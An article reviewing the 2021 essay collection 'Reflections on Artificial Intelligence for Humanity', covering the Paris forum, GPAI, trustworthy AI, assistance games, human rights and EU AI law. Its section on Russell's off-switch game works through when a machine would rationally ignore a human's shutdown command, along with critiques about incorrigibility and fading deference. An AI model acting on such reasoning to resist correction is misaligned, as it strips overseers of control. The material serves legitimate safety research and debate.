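# "Reflections on Artificial Intelligence for Humanity", edited by Bertrand Braunschweig and Malik Ghallab (2021)

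## The 2019 Paris forum and the editors' introduction

*Reflections on Artificial Intelligence for Humanity* (2021) is a collection of fifteen chapters on the ethical, legal and social effects of artificial intelligence. Springer published it as volume 12600 of its Lecture Notes in Computer Science. The chapters grew out of talks and debates at the Global Forum on AI for Humanity, an invitation-only meeting held in Paris on 28–30 October 2019. The editors, Bertrand Braunschweig and Malik Ghallab, had co-chaired the forum's programme committee. They wanted the book to help the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), an intergovernmental body that Canada and France proposed and that fourteen countries and the European Union launched in June 2020.

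Both editors come from French public research. Braunschweig was running the Saclay centre of Inria, the national institute for computer science, when CNRS Le Journal interviewed Ghallab for *Un forum mondial pour une intelligence artificielle responsable* just before the forum. He had left Inria by the time the book appeared. Inria also coordinated the national AI research programme that organised the forum, according to the Computer Vision Center's *Dr. Alicia Fornés and Dr. Dimosthenis Karatzas, invited speakers* (2019). Ghallab, a former director of the Toulouse laboratory LAAS-CNRS, works on robotics and automated planning, the study of how a machine can work out a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. The newest book on LAAS-CNRS's *Malik Ghallab* page is *Acting, Planning and Learning* (2025), which he wrote with Dana Nau and Paolo Traverso. Traverso also coordinated a chapter in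 the 2021 collection.

### From a bilateral statement to the Global Partnership

The plan that led to the forum dates from 7 June 2018, when Canada's innovation minister and France's research minister called for an international study group on AI in the *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (Global Affairs Canada, 2018). The group would bring together government experts and people from science, industry and civil society, work independently, and give early warning of effects on citizens. Ghallab told CNRS Le Journal that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had inspired the idea, though he expected the new body to run differently. The group was called the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence for about a year, and the Government of Canada still used that name in May 2019, in *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use*.

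At the G7 summit in Biarritz in August 2019, the plan became the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) and, in Braunschweig and Ghallab's account, won "a strong political mandate" from the G7 states. That description is generous, because in the G7's *Biarritz Strategy for an Open, Free and Secure Digital Transformation* (2019) the leaders only "acknowledge" the partnership "as well as other related initiatives", in a single sentence. The United States stayed out until May 2020. According to *US Joins International AI Panel*, an Associated Press story in Manufacturing Business Technology, the Trump administration feared that too much attention to regulation would hamper American innovation. It joined after negotiators had changed the group's scope. Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, said his side had made clear that GPAI "would not be a standard-setting or policy-making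 body".

Japan's position is less clear. The editors list it among the countries whose support the G7 digital ministers' meeting of May 2019 helped to secure. But in November, Koichi Akaishi, Japan's vice minister for innovation policy, said in Science|Business' *France and Canada move forward with plans for global AI expert council* (2019) that Japan was not taking part in the negotiations because the idea was "not so clear for us at the moment".

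The forum took place between the Biarritz summit and the launch of GPAI. In a notice posted by the Italian research group KDD Lab, the organisers described the forum as the "formal launch pad" for GPAI and a source for the agenda of its working groups. President Emmanuel Macron was the forum's patron. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Bernhard Schölkopf meets French President Emmanuel Macron* reports that he hosted the programme committee for dinner at the Élysée on the second evening. He gave the closing address the next day. Macron used the occasion to announce GPAI's structure: a secretariat at the OECD, the Paris-based club of mostly rich countries, and two centres of expertise, one in Paris under Inria and one in Montréal.

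On 15 June 2020 the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (2020) published its founding statement. The founding members were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, South Korea, Singapore, Slovenia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. They set up four working groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation, and asked the experts to look first at how AI could help with COVID-19. According to the French Chamber of Commerce in Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*, the Paris centre took the groups on work and innovation, and Montréal took the other two.

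### From panels to chapters

Ghallab expected about 450 participants from 24 countries, with about 150 speakers. Most came from universities and research institutes. They met at the Institut de France for a day of workshops and two days of panels, which the editors count as five workshops and eight technical sessions. The closing discussion produced little of substance. Andreas Dengel of DFKI, the German AI research centre, helped to organise the forum. According to DFKI's press release, *Responsible development of KI*, participants agreed that AI should be human-centred, respect human rights, serve growth and well-being, and protect democratic institutions. Hardly anyone there would have disputed these points beforehand, and the book is where the detail can be found.

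The people who had organised and moderated the debates wrote the chapters, each of which draws together one panel or workshop. The programme in ActuIA's *Le Global Forum on AI for Humanity se tient cette semaine* lists Raja Chatila and Virginia Dignum as chairs of the session on trust and safety, and theirs are the first two names on the chapter "Trustworthy AI". Sylvie Delacroix and Joëlle Pineau likewise chaired the session on data governance and led the matching chapter, as did Jocelyn Maclure and Stuart Russell for global challenges such as health and education. This arrangement gave the book a wide range of subjects and a shared vocabulary, but people outside the forum's organising circle were likely to be left out.

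### Social acceptability and the neglect of risk

In the preface, Braunschweig and Ghallab rank AI with writing and printing, which changed law, science and religion, and suggest that AI may bring changes as deep and much faster. They see economic competition and political initiatives as the two forces driving this change. Competition is powerful and quick to react, but its aims are mostly short-term and narrow. Political initiatives could correct it, but they depend on that same competition and on public understanding, which grows slowly. Scientists do not control the outcome either, but the editors hold them responsible for what they can do, which is to choose or adapt their research agendas, tell the public about the limits and risks of their systems, and press for institutions that reward long-term work across disciplines.

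The editors want everyone to judge AI by its social acceptability, which they distinguish from market acceptance. A product has market acceptance if people buy it or use it. Social acceptability also depends on its effects over decades on employment, social cohesion, human rights, the environment and relations between countries, and on what it leaves to later generations. A convenient service that harms people elsewhere could easily gain market acceptance without being socially acceptable. Ghallab told CNRS Le Journal that the number of people who use a technology is not enough to establish its social acceptability. He wanted experiments before large-scale deployment and, where necessary, the precautionary principle.

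The distinction is sound, but the editors do not turn it into a procedure. For example, they do not explain in the preface or introduction how a regulator should weigh the energy an automated system saves against the jobs it destroys, or who should make that judgment, beyond calling for "social deliberation". The editors admit that the criteria "may not be universal", then appeal to the values of democratic societies.

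The editors also argue that research and industry have too few incentives to assess risk, so studies of new techniques far outnumber studies of their dangers. As evidence they cite a McKinsey survey of 2,360 large companies, 58% of which had adopted AI in at least one function or business unit, and write that 13% of the adopters were acting to mitigate risks. They misread the 13% figure, which MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *2019 AI report tracks profound growth* gives only for threats to equity and fairness, such as algorithmic bias. McKinsey's *Global AI Survey* covered ten risks separately, and 21% of respondents reported action on explainability, the ability to account for how a model reaches its decisions, so at least a fifth of companies were addressing some risk.

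McKinsey's survey supports the weaker version of the complaint. Only 41% of respondents said that their organisations comprehensively identified and prioritised AI risks, and for every risk listed, fewer companies were mitigating it than considered it relevant. But the companies were describing their own conduct, and their answers are not evidence about the balance of academic research. The editors give no figures for that half of the claim.

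The introduction also surveys what others had already done about such risks. Six technology companies had founded the Partnership on AI in 2016, UNESCO had published a preliminary study of AI ethics, and the OECD had issued principles. The initiative that matters most for the rest of the book is the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI (the EU expert group), which began work in 2018 with 52 members. Its definition of trustworthy AI has three conditions, all of which must hold throughout a system's life:

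- The system is lawful: it complies with all applicable laws and regulations.
- It is ethical: it adheres to ethical principles and values.
- It is robust, both technically and socially, because a system can cause harm even when its makers mean well.

The group based its guidance on four principles (human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explainability) and added seven requirements, including human oversight and technical robustness. Several chapters adopt this definition, which is unsurprising because Chatila, Dignum and Françoise Soulié Fogelman, who all chaired sessions in Paris, were members of the group.

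Braunschweig and Ghallab pose five sets of questions that the forum had adopted. How can people certify and audit AI systems, keep data secure and remove bias? How should personal and aggregated data be governed? How will automation change the division of labour, and what measures should governments take in advance? How can people rely on digital assistants without being manipulated, and how can they take back control when a system operates outside its intended scope? How can researchers devote a substantial part of their resources to climate, the environment, health and education?

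### The layout of the book

The chapters range from 8 pages, on delegating decisions to machines, to 29 pages, on international cooperation, according to the page numbers in dblp's *Reflections on Artificial Intelligence for Humanity 2021* (2021). The editors sort them into five overlapping clusters and then match many of them to GPAI's working groups.

| Chapter | Subject | Editors' clusters | GPAI working group |
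|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Trustworthy AI | Social impact | Responsible AI; innovation |
| 3 | Data governance | Social impact; law and organisation | Data governance |
| 4 | Future of work | Social impact | Future of work |
| 5 | Delegating decisions | Ethics; social impact | Responsible AI |
| 6 | Bias and human values | Ethics; social impact | Responsible AI |
| 7 | Core AI technology | Technology; benefits and risks by field | Responsible AI; innovation |
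| 8 | Global challenges | Benefits and risks by field | Innovation |
| 9 | Constitutional law | Law and organisation | None named |
| 10 | Ethics charters | Ethics | None named |
| 11 | "Ethical by design" | Ethics | Responsible AI |
| 12 | Digital humanities | Benefits and risks by field | None named |
| 13 | Human–machine co-evolution | Technology; benefits and risks by field | None named |
| 14 | AI Commons | Technology; law and organisation | None named |
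| 15 | Global cooperation | Law and organisation | Innovation |

The chapters match the groups closely on data and work, and less closely elsewhere. The editors put Chapter 15, on how states should govern AI together, under innovation and commercialisation, presumably because no other group suited it better. They assign Chapter 9, which proposes new human rights for the age of AI, to no group, although GPAI's founders put human rights first when they listed what it was grounded in. The editors say they are naming chapters "in particular", so the list may not be complete.

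Some of the unmatched chapters stand apart from the book's main argument. Alexandre Gefen and colleagues treat AI as both a subject and a research tool for the humanities and social sciences, useful for extracting large bodies of data and analysing networks. Dengel, Laurence Devillers and Laura Maria Schaal review how people and machines create, learn and adapt together, and the ethical risks of growing attached to such machines. Amir Banifatemi and colleagues present AI Commons, a non-profit project that aims to pool data, algorithms, computing power and expertise for work on the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals.

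### Geist's criticism

Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor who attended the forum, wrote that week in a blog post, *The Global Forum on AI for Humanity*, that it "was not global". He found no speakers based in Africa or Latin America, and none from Asia apart from Japan. The big technology companies were almost entirely absent, and so were most non-governmental organisations. He was most struck that a panel on bias, at which Kate Crawford spoke about the shortage of women in AI laboratories, was followed by a panel of seven men. When the first questioner raised this, the panellists mentioned a woman who had been unable to attend.

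ActuIA's programme confirms that the session on core technology directly followed the one on bias. The panel's gender balance, however, was not typical of the planning. About half of the programme committee were women, and the chapter that came out of the session has seven authors, including Fei-Fei Li and Nicole DeCario.

The book's list of the 35 committee members and their institutions supports Geist's point about geography. Nineteen members worked in Europe, including eight in France, and ten worked in North America. Four came from Japan, one from South Korea and one from Australia. None worked in Africa, Latin America, China or India. Four of the 35 listed a company, and two of those also held a university or institute post.

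Khaled Ghedira, the one African participant on record, ran an AI laboratory in Tunis for Honoris United Universities, a private university network. The network's *Global Forum on AI for Humanity* (2019) described him as "the only representative of Africa personally invited by the organizing committee". Taking part does not mean he spoke, so his attendance does not contradict Geist's statement about speakers. If the network was right that the committee personally invited only one representative of Africa, that strengthens the case.

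No organiser answered under Geist's post. One commenter argued that an all-male panel merely reflected who works in the field. Another, Professor Céline Castets-Renard, wrote that she had known about the problem and had stayed away because of it. Braunschweig and Ghallab do not mention the criticism in their preface or introduction, where they recall "a large interdisciplinary audience".

The editors do give a reason for limiting membership, though for GPAI and not for the forum. They say the partnership should unite "like-minded countries, sharing the same democratic values". Macron had similarly warned in Paris against leaving AI to companies or to governments that "don't share our common values". A concern for shared values might explain why China was missing from the committee. It cannot explain the absence of India and Mexico, which became founding members of GPAI less than eight months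 later, or of Chile and South Africa, whose leaders had joined the Biarritz Strategy in August. Their absence is also hard to reconcile with the editors' own test, because people in those countries would have to live with the long-term effects that social acceptability is supposed to take into account.

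## Trust, safety and control of AI systems

The first of the forum's five sets of questions concerned how people can certify and audit AI systems. *Trustworthy AI* (Chatila, Dignum and colleagues, 2021) gives the book's fullest answer. It has seven parts, each by a different author. Apart from Karen Yeung's case for human rights, the parts deal mostly with what could justify people's trust in a machine: clear responsibility, dependable engineering, explanations, mathematical proof or, in Stuart Russell's part, a different definition of what machines are for.

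### Responsibility and dependability

Virginia Dignum starts from the EU expert group's definition of trustworthy AI but applies it to people. She argues that an AI system is an artefact and cannot bear responsibility. Responsibility falls on the people and organisations around it, which together with the software and the rules governing its use form a socio-technical system. They answer for what the system does and for choosing to use AI at all. Dignum also doesn't want one fixed definition of transparency, because what people need to know depends on how they use the system. Her position rules out the excuse that "the algorithm decided", but it doesn't settle how to divide the blame when a developer, a supplier and a hospital have all made defensible choices.

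Raja Chatila borrows the term "dependability" from software engineering, where it means delivering a service that people can justifiably trust. A dependable system is ready when people need it, keeps working correctly, causes no catastrophes, keeps information confidential, resists improper changes and allows repairs. Engineers in aeronautics and electricity distribution have long had methods for achieving this, but Chatila complains that developers of learning systems have largely ignored them. A learning system can have millions of parameters with no explicit causal relation to its results, so engineers cannot easily trace a failure to a faulty part.

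Chatila also concludes that people should not delegate to machines any decision that requires ethical deliberation and has critical consequences. He argues that ethics presupposes a capacity to deliberate and act freely, whereas a computer manipulates symbols within a range of options that programmers have set, directly or through training. The conclusion is easier to defend than the argument, because someone who thinks that machines could deliberate might still want a person to answer for a decision to kill. In practice, it is difficult to tell which decisions the rule covers. Chatila mentions automated driving, but when a car is about to crash there is no time to consult anyone, so its makers must decide beforehand what it will do. He doesn't explain whether that counts as delegation.

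### Understanding and explaining a system

Katharina Morik asks what it would mean to understand an AI system, using the example of the advertising beside a search result. At least four systems produce it: the search engine, an auction, the companies that bid in it, and the brands they bid for. Several of them learn from data. If the search engine shows a user the message that "similar" people clicked on an advert, "similar" may refer to the angle between two lists of a thousand weighted numbers, which is not what the user would mean by the word.

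Most users will never study the mathematics behind AI systems, so Morik proposes "care labels", modelled on the washing instructions in clothing. Each label would cover one implementation of an algorithm on one kind of hardware. It would state guarantees about error, running time, memory, energy, fairness and robustness, and scientists would devise tests to verify them. By contrast, IBM's fact sheets and Google's model cards only document a system. The idea is attractive, but Morik admits that theoretical bounds on error are not always available for deep learning, which would make labels hardest to write for the systems that most need them.

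Fosca Giannotti distinguishes between explaining a black box after someone has built it and building a model that people can understand from the start. LIME is a well-known method of the first type. Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan. LIME works in three steps:

1. It generates many slightly altered versions of the application.
2. It runs each one through the bank's model and records the answer.
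3. It fits a simple model, such as a weighted sum of a few features, to those answers. The weights indicate what mattered most in this case.

LIME works with any model because it doesn't use the model's internal workings. However, it explains an imitation of the model, which may match the original only for loan applications very close to the one being explained. Giannotti and her colleagues developed another method, LORE, which also gives counterfactual rules, such as how much more the applicant would have to earn to get the loan.

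Giannotti writes that tools that cannot explain their predictions "should simply not be adopted". She reports that few tools on the market could explain theirs, and that no standard existed for measuring how well people understand an explanation. Without such a standard, a regulator who enforced her rule would struggle to tell a faithful explanation from a merely plausible one.

### What engineers can prove

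Michael Fisher wants stronger evidence than explanations provide. He discusses formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated specification. A proof covers all situations rather than the sample covered by testing. But proofs are expensive, need a lot of computation and usually require engineers to simplify the real world first. If the simplification is inaccurate, the proof may not hold in practice.

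Fisher divides trustworthiness into reliability, whether a system always works properly, and "beneficiality", whether it does what people would want when nobody is directing it. Engineers have many ways to estimate reliability but far fewer to check beneficiality. How the system makes decisions determines what they can check.

| Kind of system | Source of its decisions | What engineers can check |
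|---|---|---|
| Automatic | The programmer, who fixed the steps in advance | The code, by formal verification |
| Trained | Whoever chose the training examples | Mostly behaviour in tests; formal verification is very difficult and often impossible |
| Adaptive | Feedback from the environment | Behaviour in tests, or an approximate model |
| Fully autonomous | An algorithm that reasons from its own principles and beliefs | The way it decides, by formal verification |

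Fisher is most hopeful about fully autonomous systems that expose the reasons for their decisions. Engineers cannot list every decision such a system will face, but they can prove that it always picks the best option given what it believes. The proof would not reveal whether those beliefs are false.

Together, these parts set a standard that most modern AI does not meet. Chatila makes "provable" robustness a condition of technical trust, and Fisher calls it irresponsible to deploy autonomous systems in critical environments without strong verification. Yet Fisher concedes that engineers can mostly only test trained systems. Giannotti concedes that the best methods for text and images are deep neural networks, which need a separate tool to explain their outputs. The paper does not say what a hospital or a government should do until AI meets the standard.

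The language models of 2026 make the problem worse because they fall into two of Fisher's categories. Developers train them on examples, but the models then plan and act with little supervision. Engineers therefore need the assurance that Fisher demands for autonomous systems, but they have only the methods he lists for trained systems.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, judged that as of July 2026 there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment, meaning their pursuit of aims that nobody intended. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, examined this claim in October 2026 in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. Limited capability will stop providing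 this assurance as the models improve. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

Research on the inside of neural networks is more encouraging. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire estimates in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, November 2026) found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. The standard view had been that individual neurons mix unrelated concepts, which makes a network very hard to read. This research is closer than LIME to what Giannotti wanted, because it examines the model itself. But knowing what most neurons do is still far from proving what the whole network will do in a new situation.

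### Russell's assistance games

Russell thinks the problem starts with how researchers define AI. In what he calls the standard model, a machine is intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives, and people supply the objectives. Planning programs minimise the cost of reaching a goal, game-playing programs maximise the chance of winning, and reinforcement learning maximises reward.

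Building machines to optimise an objective fails if the objective is wrong. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and his food and family did too. Russell's modern example is social media, where companies built algorithms to maximise clicks or engagement and then found the corrosive effects very hard to undo. Those algorithms were simple. A more capable machine would do more harm because it would pursue the wrong objective more effectively.

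Russell would instead call machines beneficial to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve *our* objectives. He puts this into three principles:

1. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The machine is initially uncertain what those preferences are.
3. The ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

An assistance game expresses these principles mathematically. Its two players, a person H and a machine R, have the same payoff function θ, so their goals never conflict. H knows θ, but R starts with only a prior P(θ), a probability for each possible θ, and updates it by observing H's actions. H often does best by teaching R, and R often does best by interpreting H's actions as lessons and asking before it takes a risk.

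Russell also writes that, under reasonable assumptions, R will let H switch it off. The argument comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which he co-wrote. R can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let H approve or stop it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose R thinks an action is worth +10 to H with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2.

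- Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Deferring to a perfectly informed H is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, because H stops the action whenever it would do harm.

R does best by leaving the switch alone, so nobody has to program it to accept shutdown. This depends on R's doubt about the value of the action. If R were certain that the action was worth +10, R would learn nothing from H's decision, and any chance of a mistaken veto would be a reason to go ahead without asking.

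However, people make mistakes. If H makes the wrong choice with probability e, deferring is worth 0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e, or 8 − 12e. That exceeds 4 only when e is below one third. When e is higher, R expects to serve H better by ignoring H. A constant e is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people err less when more is at stake, while *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg et al., 2017) allows for other patterns of error. Ignoring a person is sometimes right. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off.

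### Objections and replies

The car in the toddler example really does know better, but critics worry about a machine that wrongly thinks it does. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) records a disagreement over whether ignoring a mistaken shutdown command is a strength of the approach or a flaw. Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) argues that it is a flaw, using the older name for assistance games, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). If programmers make an error in how the machine represents human values, even a reversed sign, the machine can become impossible to correct. To be safe, it would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and reasoning over so many possibilities is intractable.

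A related objection, "fully updated deference", comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation. The objection is that a machine that defers in order to learn has less reason to defer as it learns more. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents it as an attempt to persuade Russell's Berkeley centre that its programme won't work. If R in the example becomes 99% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9.7 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, where e is the probability that H errs. R will therefore defer only if e is less than about 2%.

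One reply is that a machine that has learned what people want no longer needs correcting. That is fair, but it assumes that the machine learned correctly, which Carey doubts. Another reply appeals to the stakes. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) still counts the approach among the standard solutions, because a machine that takes a shutdown request as a warning of catastrophe will usually prefer to comply. This works only as long as the machine thinks the warning might be true.

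*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-wrote, raises a different difficulty by dropping the assumption that the person knows everything the machine knows. In one example, a person who wants to delete some files knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, while the assistant knows which version the deletion code suits. If the assistant always asks first, the best expected payoff is 1. If it runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, which could crash the computer, the payoff rises to 1.75. So even a perfectly rational person can do better with a machine that sometimes acts without asking. Giving the person more information does not reliably help, and can make the machine defer less.

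Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, questions the decision theory behind the proof, which requires a machine that maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by the rules of probability. A machine designed to give special weight to worst cases may rationally avoid information, and exact updating is computationally intractable. The machine may also misunderstand its owner's answer. In one of Neth's examples, an assistant is 90% sure that its owner would like a hotel, and asking is worth 40.5 against 40 for booking at once. A small chance of mistaking "no" for "yes", or the reverse, removes that advantage. Neth's most damaging point for the models people use today may be that nothing in the transformer, the design behind current language models, obviously corresponds to such decision rules.

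*The Specification Trap* (2025) questions the payoff function itself, drawing on Isaiah Berlin's view that some values have no common measure. If Berlin was right, there is no true θ to learn, and a machine that is uncertain only about which θ a person has does not allow for this. Russell does not go that far, but he admits that behaviour is a poor guide to preferences and that preferences change. A machine might also learn to change them to make them easier to satisfy. Russell is less worried about differences between people, since a machine can store billions of individual preference models. But someone still has to decide whose preferences prevail, and he lists such trade-offs among the open problems.

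The practical objection to assistance games is that they are too hard to compute, but supporters have made progress on this problem. *AssistanceZero* (2025) offers a method for solving larger games and argues that the approach could remove incentives for deception that arise when developers train assistants on human approval. *The Oversight Game* (2025) reports that the method gave effective help in the building game Minecraft, with more than 10^400 possible goals.

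Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, solve one class of games exactly. In their example, a person and a robot stack blocks into one of two shapes. Shape A requires the person's next block to go on the side, while shape B allows it to go on the side or on top. A robot that assumes the person is simply building will treat a side block as weak evidence for A. If the person wants A but the robot starts out only 25% confident in it, a side block raises that confidence to 40%. The robot still chooses B and completes the wrong shape, and the person can do nothing to prevent it. Their robot instead assumes that people choose moves partly to inform it. Someone who wanted B would have used the top, so the robot can infer A from a single side block.

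That result answers the intractability objection only where each goal has an action that reveals it, and a block puzzle is far simpler than running a company. Other researchers no longer rely on uncertainty to make machines obey. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks a small set of separate objectives so that safety comes before the task. Russell's theorem remains useful as a list of conditions under which a machine has reason to accept shutdown, but those conditions are more demanding than his phrase "under reasonable assumptions" suggests.

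### Delegating decisions and taking them back

In *Reflections on Decision-Making and Artificial Intelligence*, Rebecca Finlay and Hideaki Takeda approach control through institutions. They use an economists' analysis that divides a decision into prediction, judgment, action, outcome and data, with machine learning supplying the prediction. As predictions become cheaper, human judgment should become more valuable because people need more of it.

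Marzyeh Ghassemi asked the forum whether a hospital should use a model that did 90% better than doctors but was less accurate for some ethnic groups or genders. The hospital has to make that judgment before the model makes any predictions. In a project to introduce Sepsis Watch, a tool for detecting sepsis early, trust came from relationships with the staff, not from specific features of the technology. Carme Torras builds robots that feed and dress people, and has them announce each action in advance so that the person still feels in control.

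People can feel in control of an AI system without actually controlling it. Braunschweig and Ghallab say that Finlay and Takeda's chapter requires arrangements for handing control back to people, but Finlay and Takeda describe no such procedure. They recommend inclusive design, monitoring, regulation and better education. Someone who has to take over from a failing system also needs enough warning, information and practice, and they say little about any of these.

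### The four global challenges

In *AI for Humanity: The Global Challenges*, Jocelyn Maclure and Russell consider what AI might achieve in health, education, the environment and science. They argue that neither pure machine learning nor pure knowledge-based AI, in which people write down facts and rules for the machine, can solve the problems in these areas. For example, they doubt that an algorithm with no knowledge of anatomy or drugs could make sense of an intensive care patient's records. They expect AI research to return to systems that combine the two approaches, at least until someone builds human-level general-purpose AI.

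By 2026 reasoning had arrived, mostly through language models that learned medicine from text without experts having to encode it by hand. The forecast about where medical knowledge would come from therefore looks wrong. In Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), the company's MAI-DxO system asked questions and ordered tests in simulated cases. It diagnosed 83% of very hard cases correctly, against 36% for physicians with reference materials. The system was not tested on streams of intensive care data, so the original doubt stands for that setting.

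Mathematics fits the forecast better. In November 2026 a system running an Anthropic model proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers. The learned model found the proof, and Lean, a rule-based program that checks each logical step, certified it, as Scott Aaronson reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!*. This also avoids Fisher's problem with trained systems, because nobody has to verify the model if they can verify its output. But checking the output requires a formal statement of what counts as correct, and none exists for a good treatment or a good lesson.

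In education, Maclure and Russell identified fluent conversation as the weakest part of automated tutoring. Language models have since made it possible, but the effects on learning are uneven. Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (November 2026) describes a Stanford review of 1,686 papers, only 52 of which could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

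## Human rights, ethics codes and work

*Trustworthy AI*, by Chatila and colleagues, is mostly about what engineers can build or prove. The part by Karen Yeung, a legal scholar at the University of Birmingham, asks what standard people should hold AI systems to. Companies and public bodies had already published many voluntary codes of AI ethics. The codes share words such as "transparency" and "fairness", but nobody has agreed what the words require. Yeung therefore calls AI ethics an "empty vessel" that anyone, including the technology industry, can fill with the content they prefer. If a company promises fairness without defining it, it is hard to show that the company has broken its promise.

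### Human rights as the standard

Yeung would build on international human rights law instead, for four reasons:

1. It sets global standards for how people are entitled to be treated, and all its charters rest on the equal dignity of every person.
2. Constitutional democracies depend on it, so AI that erodes rights also damages the political order.
3. It has a method for resolving conflicts between rights, or between a right and a public interest. Ethics codes rarely admit that such conflicts exist.
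4. Courts have applied the method in many rulings, which developers can consult, and victims have institutions to complain to.

The last two reasons are the strongest. A code that lists privacy beside safety is little help to an engineer who has to trade one off against the other. The first reason is weaker, because governments agree on the text of the Universal Declaration far more than on enforcing it. Also, the treaty Yeung uses as her example, the European Convention on Human Rights, covers only Europe.

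Under the Convention, states may limit some rights, such as private life and freedom of assembly, if they meet certain conditions. Suppose that police want to install live facial recognition at a railway station, where software would compare every passing face with a watchlist. They would have to show four things:

1. A public law governs who can go on the watchlist, where the cameras can go and how long police keep the images.
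2. The purpose is one that the Convention allows, such as preventing crime.
3. The scheme is necessary, so officers with photographs could not do the job nearly as well.
4. The benefit is in proportion to the intrusion on everyone who walks past.

An invented example illustrates the fourth condition. Of 50,000 passengers in a day, ten are on the watchlist. The software spots eight of them and wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others. Police get 58 alerts, about 50 of which point to innocent people. That may be acceptable if the ten are wanted for murder and a false alert leads to a minute's conversation. It is much harder to defend if the ten are wanted for shoplifting, or if most of the innocent people flagged belong to one ethnic group. Two careful judges could still disagree about a case in between. But the police would have to produce evidence on each point, which a pledge to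 "respect privacy" would not require.

Yeung doesn't trust companies in a competitive market to "mark their own ethics homework", so she wants a regime required by law. Its four principles are design and deliberation; assessment, testing and evaluation; independent oversight, investigation and sanction; and traceability, evidence and proof. At the station, this could mean consulting passengers before buying the system, measuring its errors for different groups, giving a regulator the power to stop it, and logging every alert. Yeung, Howes and Pogrebna (2020) describe the regime more fully in *AI Governance by Human Rights Centred-Design, Deliberation and Oversight*.

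Yeung concedes that rights are abstract and their boundaries change, so engineers can translate only part of them into software. She also acknowledges that human rights don't cover everything a society values, and that the regime would need much more research before anyone could run it.

European experience supports the last concession. In May 2023 the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for technical standards that developers could use to comply with its planned AI law. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, records that the two bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had appeared.

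### Casonato's five rights

Yeung relies on existing rights, but Carlo Casonato, a constitutional lawyer at the University of Trento, thinks AI calls for some new ones. In *AI and Constitutionalism*, he argues that constitutions exist to limit power and must now limit the power of the few companies with the data and money to run advanced AI. Informed consent cannot do this, because people accept terms they have never read. He compares internet users to employees, whom the state protects because they are too weak to bargain alone.

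Readers can check his five new or renewed rights against two laws. The EU's AI Act, published in July 2024, regulates systems according to the risks they pose. The Council of Europe, the organisation behind the European Convention on Human Rights, opened a separate treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty binds only the states that ratify it and leaves them wide discretion over how to comply.

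| Casonato's right | EU law in late 2026 | Council of Europe treaty |
|---|---|---|
| To know whether one is dealing with a person or a machine | Applies since August 2026 | States must seek to ensure that people are told, where the context calls for it |
| To a clear explanation of a decision | Covers decisions based on listed high-risk systems, whose rules start in December 2027 | People must get enough information to contest a decision |
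| To a decision with a significant human part | Data protection law restricts fully automated decisions; oversight duties for listed high-risk systems start in December 2027 | General duty of oversight |
| To privacy, stricter online and looser in medical research, and supporting a ban on facial recognition in public | Ban on live police use in public since February 2025, with exceptions | General duties on privacy and equality, but no ban |
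| To free education about AI | No such right; the 2024 Act told companies to train their own staff | States must promote digital literacy |

The first of Casonato's five rights has fared best. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the duty to disclose AI interactions took effect on 2 August 2026. The rules for listed high-risk systems, in areas such as recruitment and credit, were due to start on the same day, but the EU postponed them by 16 months. The Council gave the amendment its final approval in June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act too demanding and complains that the amendment only delayed the rules. Those who want stronger rights have as much reason to be disappointed, since two of the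 five depend heavily on the postponed rules.

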